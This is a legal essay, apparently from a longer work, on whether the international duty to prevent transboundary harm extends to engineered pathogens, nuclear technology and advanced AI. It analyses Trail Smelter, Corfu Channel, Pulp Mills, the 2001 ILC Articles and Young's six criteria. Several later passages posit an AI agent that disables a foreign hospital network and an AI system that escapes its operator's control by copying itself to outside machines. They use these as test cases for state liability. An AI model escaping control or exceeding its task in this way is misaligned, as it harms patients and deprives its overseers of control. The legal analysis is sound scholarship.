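# Objections to extending the law of transboundary harm to catastrophic technologies

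## The duty to prevent transboundary harm and the proposal to extend it

International law obliges every state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory, or otherwise under its control, do not cause significant harm in other states, whether or not they share a border with it. Lawyers call this the duty to prevent transboundary harm, or the no-harm rule. They usually trace it to the Latin maxim known as *sic utere tuo*, which says that people must use their property without injuring another's. The fullest written version of the duty is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts who codify and help develop international law.

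Some lawyers now argue that the same duty already binds states that host catastrophic technologies, meaning technologies whose failure or misuse could kill or harm people on a global scale. They mainly mean high-risk biology, nuclear technology and advanced AI. Their claim, "the extension" for short, is about the law as it is (*lex lata*). The claim that the law ought to develop in this direction (*lex ferenda*) is separate. The same author often makes both claims, sometimes in the same paragraph, but an objection can defeat one without affecting the other.

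### How custom forms

The general duty to prevent transboundary harm belongs to customary international law, or custom, which is unwritten and binds states generally, whether or not they have signed a treaty. A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, and no treaty imposes the duty on all states for all activities.

A rule of customary international law requires both state practice and *opinio juris*. State practice is what states do and say in their official conduct, including legislation, diplomatic protests and speeches in UN committees. It must be widespread and fairly consistent, but need not be unanimous. *Opinio juris* is the belief among states that the law requires or permits the practice. Governments almost everywhere roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but this is not a customary rule because nobody thinks the law requires it. Most lawyers accept that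 a state can stay outside a customary rule if it objects openly and persistently while the rule is forming.

Treaties and other texts can contribute to this process. According to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2020), El Salvador's delegate said in October 2019 that principles the Commission had drafted on compensation could influence what states do, and that this practice could in turn become binding custom.

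In theory, courts identify customary law but do not make it. A judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, binds only the parties to that case. An advisory opinion, which answers a legal question from an authorised body, is not binding. In practice, lawyers rely heavily on both as evidence of what the law is, and for the duty to prevent they rely on them more than on any survey of what states do.

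Creating a new rule of customary law requires new state practice, but applying an existing general rule to new facts does not, just as a law against poisoning covers a poison invented after the law was passed. Much of the dispute over the extension is about whether its proponents are applying an existing rule or creating a new one.

### From a smelter to a pulp mill

Almost every account of the duty to prevent transboundary harm starts with the case of a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, where a Canadian company processed large quantities of lead and zinc in a river gorge about seven miles from the United States. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the smelter's sulphur dioxide damaged crops, trees and soil across the border in Washington State. The US government complained to Canada's, a joint commission investigated and reported in 1931, and the two governments signed a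 convention in April 1935 to settle the matter.

Under the convention, which the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) reproduces in full, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for all damage before 1932. The two governments also set up a tribunal of an American, a Canadian and a Belgian, and each government named a scientist to assist it. They asked the tribunal whether damage had continued since the start of 1932 and what Canada owed for it, whether the smelter should have to stop causing damage, what controls it should operate under, and what compensation should follow from those rulings. The tribunal was to apply American law on comparable questions as well as international law, and to consider both governments' wish for a solution fair to everyone concerned.

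In 1938 the tribunal ordered a further $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law. It was not ready to rule on the future. The arbitrators had told the governments that their data were inadequate, and they put a temporary regime in place while they gathered more. The famous passage is in the final award of 1941, where the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state or to people or property there. This applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. A private company ran the smelter, but the tribunal held Canada responsible in international law and told it to make sure the company complied.

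The award is weaker proof of custom than its fame suggests. The arbitrators noted in 1938 that Canada had already assumed international responsibility for the damage by signing the convention. They were also allowed to draw on American law, which they treated as agreeing with international law on the point. So they never had to show from general state practice that a state would have been bound without its consent. Evidence for that has to come from the later cases.

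The ICJ decided *Corfu Channel* in 1949, after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, with heavy loss of life. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and that Albania had not warned approaching ships. The International Law Commission quotes the judgment as saying that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". The Court stated this duty in general terms, without mentioning pollution, and applied it to a state that had accepted nothing in advance. However, the duty covers only acts the state knows about, and lawyers disagree about what the case proves for new fields.

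The Court did not state the environmental duty as general law until almost half a century later, in its 1996 advisory opinion on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is lawful. In a single sentence, it affirmed that every state has a general obligation to see that activities under its jurisdiction and control respect the environment beyond its borders, both in other states and in areas that no state controls. That sentence has become the standard citation for the duty's customary status, and the Commission cites it for that purpose. However, it contains no survey of state practice, and its subject is the environment.

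In *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju (2023) describes *Pulp Mills* (2010) as the first case in which the ICJ had to work out what diligence and cooperation require in practice. Pemmaraju led the final drafting of the 2001 Articles as the Commission's Special Rapporteur. Uruguay had authorised pulp mills and a port terminal on the river that forms its border with Argentina without first going to the two states' joint river commission, as a 1975 agreement between them required. The Court called prevention a customary rule that originates in the diligence a state owes in its own territory, and cited *Corfu Channel*. It held that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, but found no breach of the substantive ones and treated its declaration of the breach as a sufficient remedy. Argentina had a right to notice and good-faith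 negotiation, but no veto.

In 2015, the Court refined the point in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Neither country proved that the other had caused it significant harm. The Court still found Costa Rica in breach because it had built a road along the San Juan River without first assessing the environmental impact. Nicaragua did not have to assess its dredging of the same river, because the dredging carried no risk of significant harm across the border. A risk of significant harm is therefore enough to trigger the duty to assess, and a state can breach that duty before anyone abroad is hurt. The Court returned to the subject in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025, which the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, cites alongside the 2001 Articles.

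### What the 2001 Articles cover

The Articles began as an attempt to address activities that are lawful and useful but still dangerous to neighbouring states. By the 1970s the Commission was well into its work on state responsibility, but that work dealt with the consequences of wrongful acts by states. Pemmaraju recounts that Roberto Ago, the rapporteur on state responsibility, had named space and nuclear activities as examples of such lawful but dangerous activities, and that in 1978 the Commission made them a separate topic.

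The Commission worked on the topic for a long time. Members argued over whether a state should pay for harm it had taken every care to avoid, and over harm to areas that belong to no state. Developing countries were thinking of the Bhopal disaster, when gas escaped from an Indian chemical plant controlled by an American company. They did not want to answer for risks that a foreign multinational managed and that they could not assess, and a proposal to presume that the host state knew of such risks did not satisfy them. The Commission eventually separated prevention from compensation and finished the nineteen articles on prevention in 2001.

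Article 1 limits the Articles to "activities not prohibited by international law" that involve "a risk of causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences". The activity must also take place in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, and that state is called the state of origin. The International Law Commission considered listing dangerous activities but decided against it, partly because rapid technological change would soon make any list out of date.

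The Commission used the words "physical consequences" to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, because including it would have made the subject unmanageable. It explains in the commentary that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality. Its example is a weapons stockpile. Storing weapons does not entail that anyone will fire them, so their use in war is not a physical consequence of the storage. But the materials may explode or catch fire in storage, and that danger does count. A draft commentary of June 2001 by the International Law Commission (2001) was stricter: the consequence had to arise "in response to a natural law" and could not flow from "an intervening policy decision". Neither phrase is in the final version.

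Two definitions in Article 2 matter most for catastrophic technologies. "Harm" means harm to persons, property or the environment, so the Articles are not confined to environmental damage. "Risk" includes both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The Commission treats risk as the combined effect of an accident's likelihood and severity, so the Articles cover a small chance of disaster but not a very small chance of merely significant harm. "Significant" means more than detectable but less than serious or substantial, which is a lower bar than the "serious consequence" of *Trail Smelter*.

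The test for risk is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time. Failing to notice a danger does not excuse a state, because it must continually take steps to identify dangerous activities. But it is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

The central obligation is in Article 3, which requires the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or, failing that, to minimise the risk. Lawyers call this standard due diligence. It is an obligation of conduct, so a court assesses what the state did rather than the outcome. If a plant explodes, a state that regulated, inspected and enforced as it should have is not in breach, but one that never regulated may be.

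The care a state must take depends on the danger. The International Law Commission expects the care of a good government, and much more of it for ultrahazardous activities, where an accident is unlikely but would be grave. The state must keep up with changes in technology and science, require its own prior authorisation for the activity, and base that decision on an assessment of the risk abroad. It need not run a private firm's operation itself, but it must set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it. The Commission expects less of poor states than of rich ones, but it expects some vigilance from all of them. As an example of failure, it cites the Sandoz chemical spill of 1986, after which the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence and so had not prevented the pollution of the Rhine.

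The duty to prevent harm can apply even when the science is uncertain. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in 2011 that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must act on plausible indications of risk even where the evidence is insufficient. It called this precautionary approach an integral part of due diligence, as Pemmaraju reports.

The Articles themselves are not binding. The UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) records the Commission's recommendation that states turn them into a convention, but states have not done so. In 2015 the International Law Commission's web page on the project, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, listed no treaty based on the drafts. In the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022),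 governments again commended the Articles to one another "without prejudice to any future action" and put the item back on the agenda for the session that opens in 2027.

States' statements in these debates are mixed and don't clearly support either side of the argument. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the October 2019 meeting, the United States called the Articles and their companion principles on compensation innovative and aspirational, and wanted both kept as non-binding standards. The United Kingdom also wanted non-binding guidance. Iran thought that both texts contained elements of existing law but also progressive ones that states would need a long time to absorb. The Nordic countries said that the texts either reflected customary law or were non-binding guidance. Malaysia's position is perhaps the most useful because it distinguishes the document from the duty. Its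 delegate said that a binding convention might be many years off, but that states already had a general duty to act with due diligence against transboundary harm.

The Articles are not themselves binding, but the basic duty they restate can still bind all states as custom. Pemmaraju goes further, arguing that the main components, including prior authorisation, risk assessment and cooperation, have since become custom too. He is assessing his own project, and he attributes this more to judicial confirmation than to state practice. But the judgments do support him on the core duty of diligence, at least for environmental harm.

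### Four steps to the extension

Proponents of the extension can start from this settled core. Reduced to its bones, their argument runs as follows.

1. The pollution cases apply a general principle. Sulphur dioxide, sea mines and mill effluent have little in common except that a state let its territory become a source of injury to others, and that is what the law forbids.
2. The dangerous activity is under some state's control. A laboratory, a reactor or a data centre stands on somebody's territory, and the government there can license it, inspect it or close it.
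3. The activity carries a foreseeable risk of grave harm abroad. The risk need not be large, since a low probability of disaster is enough.
4. The state therefore owes other states due diligence, and the graver the possible harm, the more diligence it owes.

A state might license a private laboratory to make a virus more transmissible for research. An escape in any given year is unlikely but could be disastrous for countries on the other side of the world. On the proponents' reasoning, the state must know that the laboratory exists, have the risk to other countries assessed before the work begins, make authorisation conditional on safety measures and check that the laboratory follows them. If the state does all this and the virus still escapes, the state has not broken the duty. But if it never assessed the risk, it may have broken the law even though nothing escaped, by analogy with Costa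 Rica's road.

The argument is a deduction that takes the customary rule as given and applies it to new facts, so it does not depend on showing that states already treat AI or virology as subject to the duty. Steps two to four stay close to the text of the Articles, so the argument depends mostly on step one and on how general the principle behind the cases is. If the principle concerns injury to other states however it is caused, the technology hardly matters, but if it concerns only damage to the environment or damage by physical emissions, the extension needs support that the four steps do not provide.

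Pemmaraju, a cautious insider, suggests that diligence, prior authorisation and cooperation could "progressively be extended" beyond hazardous activities to other fields, including cyberattacks. But in the same passage he ties authorisation to an activity's foreseeable physical consequences, and adds that risks which are unrelated to physical consequences and cannot be traced to a source or causal link need treatment on a different basis. His wording also suggests that he does not think the law already extends to these other fields.

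Sergey Sayapin, a law professor in Almaty, offers a bolder and more recent version in *International Law for a Fragile World*, an essay from April 2026. He argues that AI, bioengineering and autonomous cyber operations, like ecological dangers, cross borders, build up over time and may be irreversible, and that they also loosen the link between human decisions and their eventual effects. One of his examples is the gene drive, a technique for spreading a genetic trait rapidly through a wild population. A release authorised by one state may change the ecosystems of a whole region for generations. Another example is NotPetya, malware first aimed at Ukrainian infrastructure in 2017, which went on to cause billions of dollars of damage to companies around the world.

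Sayapin concludes that due diligence must become "a continuous obligation of anticipatory risk management". He wants states to require risk assessments before high-impact AI systems go into use, to set legal rules for the safety and security of advanced genetic research, and to hold vital digital networks to binding standards of resilience. He writes that due diligence "must be reformulated" and that states "should be required" to act. His argument is mostly about what the law should become, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence of current law.

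Part of what Sayapin asks for is less new than he suggests. The Commission's 2001 commentary already covers continuing vigilance, advance assessment and attention to new technology for activities that fall within the Articles. He goes beyond existing law in calling for joint international oversight, and for collective limits on some technologies whether or not the individual state consents. Under the Articles, the states at risk have a right to be consulted but not to stop the project.

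The extension faces six objections. Some critics say that the duty covers only physical harm that travels through air, water or soil. Others say that courts made it for known damage between neighbours, and that it does not fit uncertain global disasters. A third group points to the treaties on arms control and health, and to the maxim *lex specialis*, under which a specific rule may take precedence over a general one on the same matter. Critics also argue that states have never accepted such a duty, either in what they do or in what they believe the law to be. Governments and researchers may object that it would intrude on sovereignty and scientific freedom. Some lawyers who would welcome new duties think that they should come from treaties, not from judges.

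## The objection that the duty covers only physical harm carried by air, water or soil

In the pollution cases, something leaves a site in one state, drifts or flows through the natural environment, and does damage in another. Some critics say that the duty to prevent covers only harm that travels this way. It would not cover a virus carried across a border by an airline passenger, or a computer program sent down a cable. If they are right, the argument for extending the law fails at its first step, which is the claim that the pollution cases apply a general principle.

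Sophie Capicchiano Young makes the argument most fully in *State Responsibility for COVID-19* (2021). Lawyers were then debating whether China owed other countries compensation for the pandemic. Young argued a more basic point, that contagion spreading from one country to another is not transboundary harm. Her criteria would also exclude most harm done by software.

### From a maxim to six criteria

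Young first argues that the maxim *sic utere tuo* describes a rule but is not itself one. No court could apply it literally, because people lawfully injure one another all the time. A new shop takes customers from an old one, and a central bank that raises interest rates may put people out of work abroad. The maxim does not distinguish these injuries from unlawful ones, so a lawyer who wants to hold a state responsible needs a rule with definite conditions.

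Young thinks *Trail Smelter*, the obvious place to look for those conditions, is a weak precedent. She calls the award "dubious" as a guide to other kinds of event, especially human movement and contagion. *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* (2023), by the American law professor Russell Miller, quotes that passage and disputes it. Young draws on two earlier American critics, Thomas Merrill and Alfred Rubin, who both doubted that the award supported as much as later lawyers claimed. Rubin remarked in 1971 that every discussion of the international law of pollution has to start and end with a mention of the case. But on his reading, as Miller reports it, the award did not widen the protection of injured states, because the older law had forbidden all interference with another state's territory, while the arbitrators tolerated interference that caused no serious injury. Canada had also accepted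 responsibility in advance, which further weakens the award as a precedent.

Young then assembles her own test from environmental law, treaties and court decisions. For her, harm is transboundary harm only if it meets six criteria:

1. Human activity caused it.
2. It results from a physical consequence of that activity.
3. Its effects cross a national border.
4. It is severe enough to matter legally.
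5. The activity involves the use of property or territory.
6. The harm reaches the other state through a shared natural resource, meaning air, water or soil.

Oscar Schachter, an American international lawyer, set out the criteria of human activity, physical consequence, border and severity for environmental harm in 1991. Xue Hanqin, who later became vice-president of the ICJ, adopted them in her 2003 book on transboundary damage. Young adds the use of property or territory and the shared natural resource.

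A natural outbreak meets neither of the added criteria. Falling ill in a territory is not a use of it, and a sick traveller is not a shared natural resource such as air, water or soil. But Young concedes that a laboratory origin might satisfy the property criterion. If it does, a laboratory leak would fail only the shared natural resource criterion. This concession matters more for the extension than for her own question, because proponents worry most about deliberate research at a known site that a government could have stopped.

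### What the cases require

The property criterion has some support in the wording of the decisions, but it excludes very little. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal referred to a state's use of its territory, and the ICJ in *Corfu Channel* referred to a state allowing its territory to be used. In 1996 the Court referred instead to activities within a state's jurisdiction and control, which include almost anything that people do deliberately in a building or with a machine. The criterion makes a difference mainly for natural events, such as a virus passing from a wild animal to a hunter. Even for these, Miller would treat a failure of regulation, for instance in food safety, as enough.

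It is harder to find in the decisions a requirement that the harm pass through a shared natural resource. In the pollution cases, the smelter's fumes travelled by air, and the disputes between Argentina and Uruguay and between Costa Rica and Nicaragua concerned rivers. The judges did not have to decide whether a natural carrier was necessary, because each case clearly involved one. The farmers in Washington State also lived in a river valley, but that does not make a valley a legal requirement. The presence of a natural carrier in all the decided cases may be part of the rule, or it may only reflect which disputes happened to reach a court.

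*Corfu Channel* could weaken either side's argument. The British ships struck the mines inside Albanian waters, so nothing drifted across a border. The sea did not carry the harm from one state to another, even if one could call it a shared resource. If the judgment applies the duty to prevent, then that duty can cover harm that no natural medium carried and that never crossed a border, and two of Young's criteria are wrong as general requirements. If it applies some other duty, the case does not refute her criteria, and proponents of the extension can no longer rely on their best authority from outside environmental law.

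The later case law favours treating it as the same duty. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ cited *Corfu Channel* when it explained where the customary rule of prevention comes from. *Corfu Channel* was about naval mines, which suggests that the rule is not confined to shared natural resources. Still, the Court has declared the duty customary only in disputes or opinions that concerned the environment, and no judgment has applied the modern duty, with its assessments and prior authorisation, to harm without a natural carrier. No international court has required harm to meet the sixth criterion, and none has had to decide a modern prevention case in which the harm did not meet it.

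Young's argument about the 2001 Articles is weaker. She writes that they do not define transboundary harm, and that the harm must fall on air, water or soil. But Article 2 defines it as harm in the territory of a state other than the state of origin, or in other places under that state's jurisdiction or control. It also lists persons and property alongside the environment. A person who dies of poisoning has therefore suffered harm under the Articles even if the soil and water nearby are clean.

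Young can be read more charitably as filling a gap in Article 2, which defines where the harm must occur and who or what must suffer it, but not how it gets there. She fills the gap by requiring that the harm travel through a shared resource. But Article 1 already addresses this by requiring the harm to come about through the activity's "physical consequences", a phrase the International Law Commission chose without adding anything about air, water or soil. Young's sixth criterion is therefore a proposal to narrow the text. The physical-consequence criterion, which she took from Schachter, is a real limit and a greater obstacle to the extension, at least for AI.

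### Replies from the pandemic debate

Miller answers the attack on *Trail Smelter* by denying that he needs it as a precedent. The ICJ's Statute ranks judicial decisions as a subsidiary source of law. A decision can therefore illustrate a customary rule without being its origin, and the facts of the smelter do not fix the rule's limits. This is correct, but it also costs him something. If the rule comes from the conduct and convictions of states, then its breadth depends on them too, and the treaties that Miller lists concern biodiversity, the climate and watercourses. (He also counts the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 as a treaty, which it is not.)

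Miller's argument about what counts as harm is stronger. He points out that the parties in *Pulp Mills* agreed that an impact assessment must cover effects on people and property as well as the environment. In its 1996 opinion, the ICJ had described the environment as "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings". Miller thinks that even a judge who wanted to keep the duty within environmental law would therefore have to count illness and death. Together with Article 2, this shows that harm need not be damage to air, water or soil, but it leaves open whether harm must travel through them.

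Miller's most interesting example is a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1906. Missouri complained that Illinois was letting Chicago's sewage run through a new canal into the Mississippi basin. Deaths from typhoid in St. Louis had more than doubled in the few years since the canal opened. Missouri lost because it could not prove where the bacteria came from. Experiments on whether they could survive the journey downstream were inconclusive, and other towns also discharged sewage into the river. According to Miller, though, nobody seems to have disputed that one state could be held responsible for disease in another if the proof was good enough. The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators later cited the case, so their rule drew partly on a decision about infectious disease. But if the typhoid did come from Chicago, the river carried it, so this example too is consistent with Young's objection.

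Miller does not directly answer the objection about the carrier. He reduces the duty to serious harm, causation and a remedy, and he would count intangible as well as tangible harm. His summary does not mention physical consequences or natural carriers. He writes in a footnote that the lists by Schachter, Xue and Young largely cover the same elements as his own, but he does not address the disagreement. He also quotes the *Trail Smelter* rule with an ellipsis in place of "by fumes", the two words a critic would most want to discuss. The omission does not refute him, since the tribunal was deciding a dispute about fumes and may have used the words only for that reason.

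To show practice outside environmental cases, Miller cites judgments on armed conflict, including the ICJ's 1986 ruling on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. This is weak evidence, because the Court decided that part of the case under the rules against intervention and the use of force. The United States was also arming and training the rebels itself, which is quite different from failing to inspect a private laboratory.

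Gábor Bazsó, a Hungarian lawyer, argues in *All Roads Lead to the Hague?* (ELTE Law Journal, 2021) that the human body carries the virus behind COVID-19 across borders, and that no international court has ruled out this kind of carrier. He grants that the virus does not blow from one country to the next, since people generally catch it from someone a metre or two away. He accepts more of the traditional framework than Miller does, requiring that the harm be transboundary and physical, which includes illness and loss of life but not economic loss. He also notes that Xue wrote of harmful effects travelling through air, water or soil, so Young's sixth criterion has some precedent in the literature.

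That last point is true but proves little, because no court has accepted it either. For a decision in support, Bazsó cites the *Iron Rhine* arbitration of 2005, which concerned Belgium's right under an 1839 treaty to run a railway across Dutch territory. The tribunal held that environmental protection applied when Belgium exercised this right. The railway and any damage from it would both have been in the Netherlands, so Bazsó concludes that harm need not travel through air, water or soil to be transboundary. That conclusion is too broad, because the treaty had brought Belgium's activity inside the Netherlands, so nothing needed to cross the border. The case shows that harm needs no carrier when one state acts on another's territory, but not that anything can serve as a carrier when a state acts within its own.

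Bazsó also cites the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, whose study group on due diligence thought that the duty reaches beyond environmental law. But by his account, the group added that the broad duty in *Corfu Channel* operates only through the more specific forms it has taken in particular fields. If so, the duty does not operate for a new technology until a specific form has developed to cover it. Young would reach the same result by different reasoning. Bazsó does not address this difficulty, which anyone who wants to apply the duty to AI will have to resolve.

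Another reply keeps the requirement of a carrier but reads it more loosely. Air and rivers matter because they carry what they contain from one state to another. Travel and freight also move between states in great volume, and they carry viruses with them. On this reading, a pandemic crosses borders in much the same sense as smoke does. The Articles do not confine the duty to neighbouring states or to a fixed list of activities.

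The comparison is good but imperfect, because a government can close an airport or quarantine arrivals but cannot stop the wind. This difference may be the best reason to keep something like Young's criterion, which would confine the duty to harm that the receiving state cannot stop at its own border. But this reason holds only where border controls are effective. A new and highly transmissible virus may reach dozens of countries before anyone identifies it, in which case the receiving states would have had no more chance to keep it out than the Washington farmers had to keep out sulphur dioxide.

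### People as pollution

Young also objects on moral grounds that if contagion is a transboundary harm, the law treats people who carry a disease like pollutants. She has in mind a precedent from refugee law. In 1939, as Jews were fleeing Nazi Germany, the British lawyer Robert Jennings relied on *sic utere tuo* to argue that a state wrongs its neighbours if it drives part of its own population onto them. Later writers developed the idea and connected it with *Trail Smelter*. Their purpose was humane, since they wanted the persecuting government to bear the cost, but the argument treats the refugees themselves as the damage. Peavey-Joanis, in *A Pyrrhic Victory* (2006), objected that treating human beings as a harm is bad law as well as unjust.

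The warning is serious, and the politics of 2020 made it more so. Miller, who wants to apply the duty to the pandemic, begins by rejecting the xenophobic rhetoric about China. But a state that complains of an influx of refugees is objecting to people's arrival, while a state that complains of an epidemic is objecting to the illness, whose first victims include the travellers. A lawyer can therefore call the virus the source of harm without calling the passengers one, just as the fumes in *Trail Smelter* were the pollutant and the wind only carried them.

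However, a duty of due diligence would raise the worry again. If a state must take all appropriate measures to stop a disease from leaving its territory, the most obvious measures once an outbreak has begun are exit bans, quarantine and sealed cities, all of which restrict people. Other states could then complain that the state of origin had let too many of its residents travel. The law would not class those residents as pollution, but it would give their government a reason to treat them as a hazard to be contained. States would still have to respect human rights when they applied such measures, and a duty of reasonable effort does not oblige a state to do whatever would be most effective. Even so, the duty would push governments toward the treatment of people that Young fears.

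Young's warning is much weaker for laboratories, because the important precautions come before anyone is infected. A government can license the research, require an assessment of the risk to other countries, inspect the ventilation and limit which experiments go ahead. These measures apply to a site and its operators, so a claim that a state failed to supervise a laboratory can be made without treating travellers as objects of control. The warning therefore supports framing the duty around containment at the source, but it gives little reason to exclude laboratories. It hardly applies to AI, because sick or displaced people don't carry the harm that software causes abroad.

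### Four cases against the six criteria

The table applies the six criteria to four accidents. In the AI cases, a company in one state operates the system and nobody there intends harm abroad.

| Criterion | Engineered pathogen leaks from a laboratory | Radioactive fallout | AI agent disables a foreign hospital network | AI system escapes its operator's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity | Met: the research | Met: the weapons test or running of the reactor | Met: the company runs the agent | Met when the company builds and runs the system; less clear for what the system does later |
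| Physical consequence | Met: infection | Met: radiation | Disputed: the agent sends data, but patients die | Not met by escape alone |
| Crossing of a border | Met, once an infected person travels | Met | Data cross; the physical effects begin abroad | Met only if the system or its effects reach another state |
| Severity | Met if the disease spreads seriously | Depends on the dose | Met if patients die | Unknown until the system does damage |
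| Use of property or territory | Probably met, as Young concedes | Met | Met if the agent runs from the state's territory | Met at first; doubtful once copies run elsewhere |
| Shared natural resource | Not met if people carry the disease | Met: air or sea | Not met | Not met |

Fallout is the easy case because air carries it across borders, as it does smoke. Australia and New Zealand took France to the ICJ in 1973 over nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and Australia claimed a right to protect every individual in its population from fallout. The Court ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory while the case was pending. In 1974 it dismissed the claims because France had undertaken to stop. Miller overstates the interim order by treating it as an endorsement of the duty, since such an order preserves a right that a party claims without deciding whether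 the right exists. But Australia's claim would have met Young's criteria if the dose was high enough. The duty can therefore cover nuclear technology even if Young is right about everything else.

The pathogen meets, or probably meets, five of the six criteria, and the remaining one produces strange results. Suppose that a laboratory stores its waste badly, and a dangerous microbe gets into a river that flows into the next country and kills people there. This meets Young's test. If the same carelessness instead infects a technician who flies to that country, and the same number of people die, the test is not met. The government's failure is the same in both cases, and it could have prevented the deaths in either by inspecting the laboratory. It is hard to see why its legal duty should depend on how the microbe left, and for leaks of this kind the criterion looks like an accident of the early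 case law.

The second country could have screened the technician, but it could also have tested the river, so this does not distinguish the two cases. The precautions a receiving state could have taken affect how much compensation it should get, but not whether the other government should have inspected the laboratory. In *Trail Smelter*, Miller finds, the arbitrators took account of the American farmers' own practices when deciding compensation.

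The AI agent is harder to bring under the duty than the pathogen. Neither case meets the criterion of a shared natural resource, but that criterion has the weakest support. The added difficulty comes from Schachter's older elements, which require that the harm be a physical consequence of the activity and that physical effects cross the border. When an agent disables a hospital network, the electrical or optical signals that cross the border are physical in a trivial sense, but they hurt nobody themselves. The harmful effects start inside the hospital. An opponent of the extension could therefore give up both of Young's additions and still argue that the older framework excludes the case.

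If a system escapes by copying itself to machines that its operator does not control, and then does nothing, no other state has suffered an injury that Article 2 would recognise. A proponent would say that the state of origin should still have assessed the risk of escape beforehand, much as Costa Rica should have assessed its road. But the proponent must also say what physical harm the escape threatens, and how. A general statement that an uncontrolled system might do anything is not enough to identify a risk of significant harm abroad.

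Jurisdiction also becomes less certain as copies of an escaped system spread. The state of origin had control over the company and the data centre, but it may have none over a rented server on another continent. A 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights offers a partial parallel. Bazsó explains that it linked a state's obligations to control over the harmful activity, even where the victims are outside the state's territory. By that reasoning, the original state would remain answerable for how it supervised the company before the escape, but not for failing to switch off machines it cannot reach.

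### Harm that travels as data

The AI cases depend on the meaning of "physical consequences", and lawyers can apply the word "physical" to different steps in the chain of events. The hospital case runs roughly as follows. A company in state A gives an agent a task. The agent, running on servers in A, sends commands to a hospital in state B. The hospital's network fails, doctors lose access to records and test results, treatment stops or goes wrong, and patients die.

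If "physical" describes the outcome, a network failure that kills patients by stopping their treatment qualifies, because death is physical harm however it is caused. Bazsó reads the requirement in roughly this way when he counts loss of life but not economic loss. This reading also fits the Commission's aim of excluding the effects of economic policy, since such a failure has little in common with a change in interest rates.

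If the word describes the activity, the case probably fails, because the commentary traces the harm to a physical quality of the activity itself. A data centre consumes electricity, gives off heat and can catch fire, but the patients in B die because of what the agent's instructions did to other machines. A supporter of the extension could answer that the power to change the state of a distant machine is itself a physical quality, since computers work by physical processes. Computers do work that way, but this reading would bring in almost everything that anyone does with a computer, including the bank transfers that put monetary policy into effect, so the limit would exclude very little.

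Suppose that an AI agent in state A mistakenly opens the gates of a dam in A, and the water floods a town downstream in state B. The agent only sent data, but no lawyer would doubt that the flood is a physical consequence of an activity in A. Suppose instead that the agent sends the same kind of command over the internet to a dam inside B, and causes the same kind of flood. Only the first flood counts if physical effects must cross the border, but both count if it is enough that an activity in A causes physical harm in B. The text of Article 2 supports the wider reading, since it refers only to where the harm occurs, while the commentary's remark about physical quality supports the narrower one. Neither settles the question, because the Commission was not thinking about remote commands when it wrote them.

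The Commission's stockpile example also bears on who or what set the harm in motion, because it covers an accidental explosion but excludes firing the weapons in a war. If a criminal in a third country directs an AI agent to attack a hospital, the deaths follow from a new human decision, and the state that hosts the system can argue by analogy that the case resembles firing the weapons. If the agent brings down the hospital's network as a side effect of an ordinary task, and no person chose that result, the case is closer to the explosion. Likewise, a pathogen leak resembles the explosion, while the theft and deliberate release of a pathogen resembles firing the weapons.

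Loss of control over AI may fit under the Articles more easily than misuse does, because no human decision comes between the activity and the harm. Public debate, by contrast, often treats misuse as the more familiar danger and loss of control as the more speculative one. A government might reply that the agent's own choice is such a decision, but that seems the weaker view. The agent is not a state or a person in law, and a company that runs it is in much the same position as one that runs any other hazardous equipment whose behaviour it cannot fully predict. The Commission also dropped the draft commentary's reference to an intervening policy decision.

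Even on the wide reading, a claimant would have to connect the command to the deaths. Hospitals have backups, which may have failed for unrelated reasons, and some of the patients might have died anyway. Bazsó suggests that for pandemics a court need not find a single cause. It would be enough that the state's failure was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient to produce the harm. Under this test, if the deaths required both the agent's command and a faulty backup, the command would still count as a cause. But it is unclear whether courts would adopt such a test, and it would not help a claimant who cannot trace the command.

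Much of the damage that software does is financial, and the duty offers less protection against it. On Bazsó's view, an attack that costs companies billions but injures nobody causes no harm of the relevant kind. *Trail Smelter* supports the same conclusion for indirect losses, since the arbitrators refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, calling such damage "too indirect, remote, and uncertain". Destroyed equipment would count as harm to property, but it is an open question whether destroyed data would. An argument that applies the duty to AI because of its "physical consequences" therefore covers the disasters in which people die or machines break, which are also the ones proponents have in mind when they discuss catastrophic technologies.

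Proponents can also rely on custom instead of the Articles. The phrase "physical consequences" limits the scope of the Articles but not necessarily that of custom, and *Corfu Channel* contains no such phrase. However, the Articles and their commentary provide most of the detail that the extension relies on, including prior authorisation and the inclusion of low-probability disasters, while *Corfu Channel* covers only what a state *knowingly* allows. For a laboratory leak, a proponent can claim the detailed duty, because infection is a physical consequence on any reading. For an AI agent, the proponent has to choose between the detailed duty, which may not apply, and the general one, which applies but may require little until the government knows of the danger. Whether states have accepted anything more demanding for harm done through computer networks depends on what they have said and done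 about cyber operations.

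## The objection that the duty was made for known damage between neighbours

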